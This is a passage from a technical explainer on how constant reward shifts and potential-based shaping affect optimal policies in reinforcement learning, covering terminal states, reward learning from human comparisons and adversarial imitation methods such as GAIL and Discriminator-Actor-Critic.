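| Path | Original return | Shifted rewards with the correction | Shifted return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
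| short | 2 | −8 | −8 | −10 |
| long | 2.71 | 0, 0, −9 | −7.29 | −10 |

Both paths change by exactly −10, and "long" remains best.

When the algorithm treats a time limit as truncation, the last step should get the ordinary c, because the estimate of future value already includes the later shifts. An algorithm that counts no reward after the time limit needs the correction at that last step too, unless every episode has the same length.

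The correction grows as γ approaches 1. With c = −1, it is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999, and without discounting it is infinite. For an undiscounted task with a known limit of N steps, a designer can instead add the constant for all unused steps at the end of the episode, so that the last of T steps receives an extra c(N − T + 1). This changes every episode's return by cN. In the two-path example with N = 3 and c = −1, "short" then has a return of −1 and "long" a return of 0, which preserves the original difference of 1. However, the final reward will be noisy for an agent that cannot observe how many steps have passed, and in many tasks it is simpler not to shift the rewards.

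### Shifting rewards to steer exploration

Some researchers shift rewards on purpose, because a shift changes how an agent explores. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies algorithms that estimate action values with a neural network. The network's first estimates are usually near zero. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 lowers the correct values in an endless task by 50, so the first estimates are far too high. Whenever the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls, and untried actions look better by comparison. A positive shift makes the first estimates too low, so the agent favors actions it has already tried.

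Sun and colleagues used both directions:

- In offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot check its guesses, a positive shift improved two existing algorithms and a negative one made them worse.
- In simulated robot control, they trained three value networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. This beat the unmodified algorithm in all five environments.
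- In MountainCar and four grid-navigation tasks, a shift of −0.5 improved exploration. A bonus for unfamiliar states made learning worse than no bonus as long as it was positive, and helped once they subtracted a constant to make it negative.

They state that adding a constant c to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, without limiting the claim to tasks that never end. However, their derivation adds c/(1 − γ) to every action value, which assumes an endless task. Müller and Kudenko object that they omit the requirement of zero potential in terminal states, and that adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the optimal policy in tasks that end.

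The objection affects the experiments as well as the theorem. Take a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. Under a shift c, entering the goal earns 1 + c, while wandering forever earns c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, any shift above about 0.0101 makes wandering better. A negative shift doesn't cause this problem in this maze, since it only increases the advantage of arriving early. In the navigation tasks, then, the negative shift had two effects: it made the agent optimistic about untried actions, and it added a penalty for every step before the goal. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to the first effect, but the second may account for part of them. Repeating the runs with the corrected last step would separate the two.

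*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that exploration matters. Its agent adjusts the population size of a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution by generating and testing many candidates. The reward on each iteration is the improvement in the best candidate minus the number of candidates tested, and the episode ends when the search reaches its goal or a step limit. Shifts of −1, −3 and −5 all did better than shifts of 1, 3 and 5 at each of four problem sizes. At size 100, the search needed 5.42 tests per unit of problem size with a shift of −3, 6.81 with a shift of 3, and 5.31 with the best possible policy.

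A negative shift also distorts this task by penalizing iterations when the aim is to save tests. A larger population can use fewer iterations but test more candidates. But Nguyen and colleagues judged the finished policies by the number of tests, so the benefit to exploration outweighed the distortion for these shifts. A much larger negative shift might distort the task more than it helps exploration.

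### A shift that spares the terminal states

Müller and Kudenko instead start with a potential that encodes a hint and add b/(γ − 1) to it in every nonterminal state. This shifts the reward of each ordinary step by b and automatically includes the correction at the end.

Their choice of b follows from the first update in Q-learning. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. An unsuitable starting value can therefore hide even a perfect hint. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the optimal values themselves as the potential, and agents with starting estimates of −1 or 1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Their remedy, for a task whose ordinary steps all have the same reward r, is

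$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r$$

The threshold then cancels, and what remains is the sign of the original shaping term. (They also make the potential grow exponentially, because with discounting a small rise in a positive potential can otherwise produce a negative term.)

In Gridworld, the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one within 250 steps. The starting estimates were −1, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.95. With a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 training steps only when b matched the formula. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the matching b helped, but the five runs varied widely, with some learning very quickly and others not at all.

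The failures came from an unintended bonus at the time limit. For Q₀ = 0 and r = −1, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every ordinary potential by 20. Any step into a state with zero potential therefore earns an extra 20. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal, so the agent received this bonus wherever time ran out, and some runs kept returning to such a place. The bonus would not have arisen if the algorithm had kept the potential at cut-offs and included future value there, as the previous section recommends.

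They tested Cart Pole and Mountain Car with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, where each step earns a reward of 1, the potential was higher the more upright the pole. Values of b at or below zero led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while positive values left performance close to zero. With the correction, at γ = 0.99 and b = −1, ordinary steps earn about 0 and letting the pole fall brings an additional penalty of 100. Without the correction, a step with the pole up would earn nothing and a fall would bring no penalty.

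In Mountain Car, each step earns −1, and Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Only b = 0 and b = 1 reliably produced a policy that reached the hilltop, and b = 1 did best, as the formula predicts for initial estimates near zero. Sun and colleagues got better results in the same problem from a negative shift. The findings are compatible because the best sign of the shift for learning can differ even within one environment. Sun and colleagues wanted their agent to try everything, while Müller and Kudenko wanted theirs to follow a hint.

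### Average reward and reward centering

In a task that never ends, a designer can also judge a policy by its average reward per step. Adding a constant c to every reward changes every policy's average by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Naik and colleagues use this property to make learning easier. Their method, reward centering, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

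Subtracting the average reward helps because most of a state's discounted value is an offset shared by every state, equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ. In the paper's three-state example, the average reward is 1 and the values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the learner no longer has to estimate a number near 100 before it can distinguish values that differ by about 1 or 2.

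Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on a task in which an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers, and added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five versions, but ordinary Q-learning behaved quite differently in each. With centering, it learned in much the same way in all of them. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering also improved the reward rate of larger algorithms. In simulated robot tasks, the average improvement was about 9 to 158 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Naik and colleagues limit the method to tasks that never end, and they use the grid with a reward of −1 per step to show why.

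Shaping also preserves the optimal policy in average-reward tasks if the potential is bounded and the shaping term is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without the discount factor. Over n steps, these terms sum to the last potential minus the first, so their average goes to zero as n grows. If the term is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) instead, it lowers the average reward by (1 − γ) times the average potential, which can change the optimal policy. Suppose an agent can stay in a state with reward 1 and potential 10, or in one with reward 0.95 and potential 0. At γ = 0.99, shaping reduces the reward per step in the first state to 0.9 and leaves the second at 0.95, so the agent now does better in the second.

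*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) extends shaping in this setting to potentials that also depend on the action. The learner must then add the potential back to its estimates before choosing an action. In the paper's experiments, the learner still found the best policy faster than without shaping when the advice behind the potential was partly wrong.

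### Shifts that nobody intended

Programmers often standardise their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. When they do this to rewards, the division is harmless because it only scales them by a positive number, but the subtraction shifts every reward by a constant. *DeepRLHacks*, a set of notes on a 2017 talk by the researcher John Schulman, records his advice to scale rewards and not shift them, because a shift "affects agent's will to live". Mapping rewards onto a range such as 0 to 1 causes the same problem unless a reward of 0 still maps to 0.

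In the two-path example, subtracting a running mean wrongly makes "short" the better path, whatever the agent does. The mean reward per step is 1 for an agent that always takes "long", 2 for one that always takes "short", and in between for any mixture. Once the mean has settled, the code therefore always subtracts at least 1, and subtracting just over 0.5 is enough to make "short" better.

Adding or subtracting a constant at every step is easily confused with subtracting a baseline from the return, which many algorithms do before they update the policy. A baseline, such as the estimated value of the current state, makes the update less noisy without altering what the agent is maximising, provided it does not depend on the chosen action. A programmer can check whether preprocessing code shifts the rewards themselves by passing it a reward of 0 after it has seen some ordinary data, since code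 that only scales rewards will return 0.

Even a shift that doesn't change the best policy can affect training through implementation details. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) examines this for PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. In a standard implementation, the two share one limit on the size of an update, so large errors in the value estimate reduce how much the policy can improve. After giving each its own network and limit, and some further tuning, the researchers found that the sign of the rewards was not the main factor in performance.

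### When each change is safe

When all episodes have the same length, adding or subtracting a constant at every step does not change which policies are optimal, because the constant is added the same number of times in every episode. Other shaping rewards can still change the optimal policies, because the agent can choose its final state, as in the earlier task with states A and B.

The table assumes a bounded potential and no reward after an episode ends. If an algorithm treats a cut-off as truncation, the row for the underlying task applies.

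| Task | Potential-based shaping | Constant shift c |
|---|---|---|
| Endless, discounted | Safe | Safe |
| Fixed horizon, with or without discounting | Safe if all possible final states have the same potential | Safe |
| Variable horizon, discounted | Safe if every terminal state has potential 0 | Safe only if the last step receives c/(1 − γ) in place of c |
| Variable horizon, undiscounted | Safe if every terminal state has potential 0, or if every episode ends and all terminal states share one potential | Unsafe in general; with a known limit of N steps, safe if the last of T steps receives c(N − T + 1) |
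| Endless, average reward | Safe if the term is Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ | Safe |

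## Learning a reward from comparisons between stretches of behaviour

Some goals are hard to write as a reward, so a program has to estimate the reward from human judgements. A person watches two clips, each a series of consecutive steps from an episode, and picks the better one. The program then looks for a reward function that explains many such choices. The choices may also determine the constant shift, depending on the lengths of the clips.

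### From choices to rewards

The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the higher sum, with some randomness. If the sums are S₁ and S₂, the probability of choosing the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the probability that one player will beat the other. If two stretches have the same total reward, the model gives a 50 per cent probability that a person will choose either one. If the totals differ by 1, the probability of choosing the stretch with the higher total is 73 per cent, and if they differ by 3, it is 95 per cent. The program adjusts its reward function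 to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Now add a constant c to the reward of every step. If the clips have n₁ and n₂ steps, the difference becomes

$$(S_1 + c\,n_1) - (S_2 + c\,n_2) = S_1 - S_2 + c\,(n_1-n_2)$$

With equal lengths the last term is zero, so every value of c explains the choices equally well, however many there are. With unequal lengths, c changes the probabilities, and enough choices will reveal it. (If people discount within a clip, the last term is c(γ^{n₂} − γ^{n₁})/(1 − γ), which also vanishes only for equal lengths.)

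The two-path example shows both cases. The step of "short" has reward 2, and each step of "long" has reward 1.

| Clips | Sums at c = 0 | Chance of choosing "long" | Sums at c = −1 | Chance of choosing "long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of "short", one step of "long" | 2 and 1 | 27% | 1 and 0 | 27% |
| One step of "short", three steps of "long" | 2 and 3 | 73% | 1 and 0 | 27% |

The shift of −1 makes "short" the better path, but comparing one-step clips doesn't reveal this. In the second row, the log odds of choosing "long" are 1 + 2c. If the differences in reward between steps are already known, about 100 choices determine c to within roughly 0.22, which is enough to distinguish 0 from −0.5, the shift at which the ranking of the two paths reverses.

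A program can also make the clips equally long by adding two steps in the absorbing state ⊥ to "short". The second row stays the same if the reward for those steps is fixed at 0. If the shift applied to them too, "short" would have a sum of −1 at c = −1 and the chance of choosing "long" would again be 73 per cent, so the shift would not affect the comparison.

### What comparisons can determine

Comparisons can also distinguish between rewards that have the same best policy. Without discounting, shaping changes a clip's total reward by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The changes to two clips cancel for every potential only if the clips share both their first and last states, or if each clip ends in the state where it began. With discounting, the clips' lengths matter as well. Suppose the two intermediate states of "long" have potentials 1 and 2, and all other states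 have 0. Before shaping, the first and last steps of "long" have equal rewards, so people choose each half the time. After shaping, the first is worth 2 and the last −1, so people choose the first 95 per cent of the time, even though the best path is the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons between possible clips of all lengths determine the exact reward of every step that can occur, if choices follow the formula above and the amount of randomness is known. Their proof compares a single step with a clip that has no steps and hence a sum of zero. This difference in length fixes the zero point for rewards, so the odds of choosing the step give its reward directly.

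If people compare only whole runs from starting states, their comparisons don't determine the rewards of unreachable steps. They also can't rule out shaping by any potential that has the same value at all starting states. Skalse and colleagues fix both the potential of a terminal state and every reward after it at 0, so in a variable-horizon task this shaping is harmless and doesn't include the constant shift. In a task without terminal states, the shift does remain undetermined, but it is harmless there.

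The randomness in people's choices is useful because it shows how much better one clip is than another. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. But someone who always picks the clip with the higher total reward will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. This example comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022).

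Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length. Most practical systems use clips of a single length, and the calculation above shows that comparing such clips does not determine the shift.

### How early systems avoided the problem

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of clips of equal length, each one or two seconds long. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 of these comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two of the team's decisions made the undetermined constant shift in the reward harmless.

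The first was to normalise the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons left their position "underdetermined". The second was to remove all variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode, and the true reward included a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn about. In Atari games, a finished game still restarted, but the agent received no signal of this and so experienced one continuous episode.

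Christiano and colleagues removed the episode endings so that they wouldn't give away information about the task that should have come from people, but this also made it safe to subtract the mean reward. A programmer who copies the normalisation but keeps the endings subtracts an arbitrary constant from every step, with the effects described in the previous section. To prevent this, the imitation library raises an error when a user trains this method on a variable-horizon environment, unless the user explicitly overrides the check. According to its documentation, a program in MountainCar or CartPole need only learn whether rewards are positive or negative.

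### What happens when the endings stay

Knox and colleagues tested reward learning without removing the episode endings. Participants judged a van making deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the episode. Most moves gave −1 or −2. Participants first learned these values as amounts of money and drove the van themselves, then compared three-move clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

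In the first round of data, the two clips in each pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the choices contained no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. A reward learned from this round under the summing assumption led to a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1.

The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other. They took a clip that reached an ending, moved it one or two steps earlier, and filled the remaining time with steps in the absorbing state, whose reward they fixed at 0. With the full data, the summing method came close to the best policy. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, the score fell back to −12.7, so the failure was caused by the missing length differences rather than by too little data.

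Fixing the reward after the end of an episode at 0 assumes that people see no value in that time. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, for example if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. If people think each freed step is worth k, the program fits their choices by subtracting k from the reward of every step before the end. This constant shift is appropriate if the agent will have other work to do, but wrong if it will switch off.

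Other methods choose the constant without evidence from people. Knox and colleagues list normalisation, functions that confine rewards to a fixed range, and penalties on large parameters. All of these give the constant a definite value, so the program's output looks the same as if the data had determined it.

Training people to judge clips by their summed reward doesn't solve the problem either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers gave participants this training, but the learned rewards often still failed to produce good policies. The researchers then added synthetic comparisons that reveal the shift, and the results supported their explanation of the failures.

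### If people do not add up rewards

Comparing clips of different lengths identifies the right shift only if people add up rewards. If they judge by average quality instead, "short" scores 2 and "long" scores 1, so people choose "short" 73 per cent of the time. Suppose a program assumes that people sum rewards, and has already learned from one-step clips that the step of "short" is worth 1 more than a step of "long". It can fit the 73 per cent only with a shift of c = −1. The sums are then 1 and 0, and the learned reward makes "short" the best path.

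People who judge clips of behaviour by average quality have no preference between one good step and three equally good ones. A program that fits their choices by summing rewards therefore gives the extra steps a reward of zero, and sets the zero point at the average quality of the clips.

People may also judge by missed opportunity, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance, Knox and colleagues define this for a clip from state s₀ to state s_n as

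$$V^*(s_0) - \big(S + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

where S is the clip's summed reward and V* is the highest return available from a state. If every move costs 1, two moves towards a goal and two moves away from it both have a sum of −2. Their missed opportunities are 0 and 4, and most people would surely prefer the first clip.

Judging by missed opportunity gives the same choices as summing rewards when people compare whole episodes from the same start, but the choices can differ for clips from the middle of an episode. The last step of "long" and all three of its steps both contain no mistakes, so people who judge by missed opportunity choose each clip with probability 50 per cent. A program that assumes people sum rewards again assigns no value to the additional steps.

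Missed opportunity fits the delivery data better than summing. When Knox and colleagues tested each assumption on choices that the program had not seen, the prediction error was 0.62 for summing and 0.57 for missed opportunity, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. They also fitted a more flexible formula, which gave the value of the last state a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state a weight of −0.53, relative to a weight of 1 for the summed reward. Pure summing would give weights of 0 and 0, and pure missed opportunity would give 1 and −1. The evidence comes from a single task whose rewards the participants had learned beforehand. It is also weak evidence about averaging, because averages and sums differ only in scale when clips are equally long.

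### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what a program learns when it assumes that people compare stretches of behaviour by total reward, but they actually judge by missed opportunity. The program learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the two-path example, "short" has an advantage of −1 and each step of "long" has 0, so "long" is still best. Shaping the original reward with the optimal values as the potential produces exactly the optimal advantage, so using that advantage as the reward preserves the best policies.

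But using the advantage as a reward leaves no margin for error, because each step of the best behaviour earns zero, the same as having ended. A learned advantage is only approximate, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant added to it at every step. In an undiscounted task, if the rewards around any loop back to the same state have a positive sum, the agent does best by never finishing. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent must finish eventually, even in a task where carrying on forever would be best.

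Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In each run, they compared an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better agent was the one predicted from the loop with the highest sum.

Including steps from the absorbing state in 30 other grids moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of 0, but not all the way. The researchers warn that a bias towards seeking or avoiding the end still often arises. They recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage directly, because adding the same constant to every action's advantage does not change which action has the highest.

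This remedy works only if people judge by missed opportunity. If they sum rewards instead, the program has learned ordinary rewards, and an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose "short" for its 2 and miss the 3 available on "long". The more recent *PAWS* (2026) also learns an advantage rather than a reward, from clips of a fixed length.

### Choosing clips and checking the shift

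There are practical reasons to use clips of one moderate length. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. They tried to use the shortest clips for which viewing time grew in proportion to length, because with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. *SP3O* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which judging a very short clip depends heavily on guessing the value of its last state, while longer clips give fewer comparisons from the same number of steps.

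Determining the zero point as well requires some pairs whose segments differ in length, but the segments' reward sums should be fairly close. When the sums differ by 5, people make the same choice 99.3 per cent of the time, and estimating the difference takes about 30 times as many comparisons as when the sums differ by 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a related problem, with yes-or-no feedback on segments of varying length. Its algorithm weights each segment by its own length, because treating every segment like the longest would understate the information the shorter ones provide.

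For a variable-horizon task, the following choices help when collecting data:

- Include pairs in which one clip ends earlier, and pairs of whole episodes with different lengths. Fix the reward after the end at 0 in the code.
- Show viewers clearly that an episode has ended, and tell them what the agent will do afterwards.
- Include some pairs that repeat the same step a different number of times, using steps with a known value, such as a payment of one dollar. People who add up rewards will prefer more payments. If they are indifferent, they are probably judging by average quality or missed opportunity.

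If the episodes all have the same length both in training and in use, equal-length clips are enough.

Several checks can show that the data leave the shift undetermined:

- Count the steps before the end in both clips of every pair. If the two counts are always equal, the comparisons contain no information about the shift.
- Add a constant to every learned reward before the end and recalculate how well the rewards explain the choices. If the fit worsens only slightly over a range of constants, find the best policy at both ends of that range. If the two policies differ, the program needs more pairs of unequal length.
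- Train the reward several times from different random starting points. If the average reward varies while the fit stays the same, the shift is undetermined. Agreement proves little, because normalisation or a penalty on large parameters can select the same arbitrary constant every time.
- Watch for agents that stall or end episodes at the first opportunity, and check whether a small constant shift reverses the behaviour.

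## Learning a reward from demonstrations that end at different times

A person can demonstrate the task instead of judging clips. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Demonstrations can determine the constant shift in the reward that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot, but only if the program models the end of an episode correctly. Many imitation methods model it incorrectly, so their agents stall or quit early regardless of what the expert did.

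### What demonstrations can determine

An expert who always takes the best action reveals little, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. The theory therefore usually assumes an expert who takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q):

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

An agent behaves this way if it maximises its return plus a bonus on each step for the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. It equals the value of state s with the bonus included. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Therefore

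$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

An observer with enough demonstrations can estimate π, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that in a discounted task that never ends, any function V could be the value function, and each choice of V gives exactly one reward that explains the policy. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the n missing numbers are the values of V in each state.

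If two rewards explain the same policy, with values V and V', they differ by a shaping term with potential V − V'. Both values are zero at a terminal state, so the potential is also zero. The rewards that fit the demonstrations therefore differ by shaping that leaves the policy unchanged even when episodes end at different times.

A constant shift in the reward is ruled out if the expert's choices affect how long the episode lasts. If every route from a state to the end takes the same number of steps, the shift remains possible, because a potential that depends on the steps remaining can produce it. Without discounting, the potential −cn, where n is the number of steps remaining, adds c to the reward at each step and is zero at the end.

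In the two-path example with γ = 1, this expert takes "long" 73 per cent of the time. Under a shift of −1 the figure would be 27 per cent, so the demonstrations rule that shift out. They don't determine the separate rewards along "long", which could be 3, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1.

If the program treats the two terminal states as ordinary states with unknown values, the shifted reward of 1 for "short" and 0 for each step of "long" can also fit perfectly. It does so when the end of "long" is worth 2 more than the end of "short". An agent trained on this reward in episodes that really stop will choose "short", although the expert preferred "long".

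The entropy bonus must also stop when the episode ends. If the absorbing state ⊥ keeps four actions and the bonus continues, ⊥ has a value of log 4/(1 − γ), or about 139 at γ = 0.99, which is a large reward for finishing. Giving ⊥ a single action avoids this.

### When the individual rewards can be recovered

Further evidence can narrow down the potential. Cao and colleagues consider two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. If the two tasks differ enough, only one reward fits both policies, up to a constant. The exact condition is that the equation

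$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

holds for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant. Cao and colleagues add that removing the remaining constant requires observing a reward or value in at least one state. A terminal state provides this, because its value is known to be zero.

They also study experts with a fixed horizon and a reward that doesn't change over time. If the reward at the final state is known, a single expert's policy determines the reward up to a constant under two conditions. First, there must be some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Second, the possible action sequences must vary enough to give as many linearly independent patterns of expected state visits as there are states.

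*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a policy determines the reward in tasks with deterministic transitions. With a single starting state, the policy always determines the total reward of each path up to a shared constant. If each state-action pair can lead to every other, recovering the reward of every pair also requires that there be some number of steps T₀ after which the agent could be at any pair. A horizon of 2T₀ is then long enough. One action that leaves the state unchanged guarantees that such a T₀ exists, so Kim and colleagues advise scientists studying mice in a maze to let the mice stay still.

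Tasks with terminal states violate the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because the agent can't leave a terminal state. In the two-path example, the agent can never return to the start, and the rewards along "long" stay ambiguous. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards to change during an episode, which adds ambiguity. They set the value after the final step to zero and look for the reward that changes the fewest times.

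The exact potential may not matter for imitation alone. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that a program need only learn some shaped version of the true reward, because shaping doesn't change the differences between policies' values. When episodes end at different times, keeping those differences unchanged again requires the potential to be zero at the end of each episode.

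### A classifier as a reward

Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to estimate the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent receives more reward for steps with a higher D, but this reward isn't meant to recover the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent. If the agent comes to behave exactly like the expert, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere.

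GAIL, the best-known method of this kind, commonly uses −log(1 − D) or log D as its reward. A related method, AIRL, uses their sum, log D − log(1 − D).

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three forms rank steps in the same order, but they place zero differently. The negative form gives every step a reward at least log 4, or about 1.39, lower than the positive form does. As the first section explained, when the end is worth zero, the positive form encourages staying alive and the negative form encourages finishing early. This happens even before the classifier has learned anything from demonstrations. If an untrained classifier always outputs 0.5, the positive form favours "long" in the two-path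 example and the negative form favours "short".

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state task to show how the positive form can make imitation fail. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the agent goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the steps in both cases, so the best possible classifier gives them D = 1/2. Moves into the goal make up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so they have D = 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations, so it has D = 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards for these three moves are 0.693, 1.099 and 0.

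At γ = 0.99 the two routes have these returns:

- Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- With one loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.9801 × 0.693 + 0.9703 × 1.099 = 2.44

The loop has a higher return than the expert's route. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for entering the goal, or about 0.022. (Kostrikov and colleagues print rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms, which scales all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison.) With these rewards, the expert's route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

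Retraining the classifier doesn't solve the problem. After n loops, the reward for entering the goal rises to log(n + 2), because the agent enters it too rarely. But another loop still increases the agent's return until this reward reaches about 34.5, which takes nearly 10¹⁵ loops.

### What happened in experiments

In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, a fall ends the episode, so a reward for staying alive helps. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent there with the positive form and a classifier fixed at 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. A good score in Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned much from the expert.

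The same form failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People provided demonstrations in virtual reality, but even with 600 of them, the agent with the positive reward completely failed to imitate the experts.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training it is mostly negative because the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps. The agent then often learned to end the episode quickly to avoid further penalties.

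*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that isolate the bias. In both, an agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a terminal state. Every step earns 1 in the first task, so the agent should keep alternating, and −1 in the second, so it should terminate immediately. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation did the opposite. Comparisons between published GAIL results may therefore depend on which implementation the researchers used.

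Freire and colleagues also ran an implementation of learning from comparisons on these tasks. It compared clips of equal length and ignored endings, so every clip had the same true reward. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and the agent sometimes matched the expert but sometimes did no better than random.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, lets the classifier judge the time after the end as well. It works as follows:

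1. Take each episode from the expert or the agent. If it reached a terminal state, make its last step lead to ⊥, and append one step from ⊥ back to ⊥. An episode that stopped for any other reason, such as a time limit, stays as it is.
2. Add an indicator to the description of every state. It is 1 for ⊥, whose other entries are all 0, and 0 for ordinary states.
3. Train the classifier on random batches of the expert's and the agent's steps, including those from ⊥.
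4. Whenever the policy learns from a stored step, calculate the reward afresh from the current classifier, as log D − log(1 − D).
5. Update the policy and its value estimates with an off-policy algorithm. Because ⊥ leads back to itself, its value should approach r(⊥)/(1 − γ).

A program could insert that last value directly instead of learning it from repeated updates, but Kostrikov and colleagues found direct insertion much less stable in practice.

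Any constant in the classifier's rewards now continues after the episode ends, which has the same effect as the c/(1 − γ) correction on the last step. With the classifier fixed at 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the positive form gives every episode a return of 69.3, however long it lasts, so the agent no longer has a reason to prolong or shorten it.

In the three-state task, the repair works even with the positive form. With one step in ⊥ added to each episode, the best classifier for the looping agent gives rewards of 0.606 for moving from 1 to 2, and 0.981 both for entering the goal and for each step in ⊥. From state 2, finishing at once is worth 0.981/0.01 = 98.1. Looping once more before finishing reduces this to 0.99 × 0.606 + 0.9801 × 98.1 = 96.7, so the agent should finish at once.

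In the robot-arm tasks, the agent with learned absorbing-state rewards quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations, although they were noisy and not always optimal.

### Several ways to end

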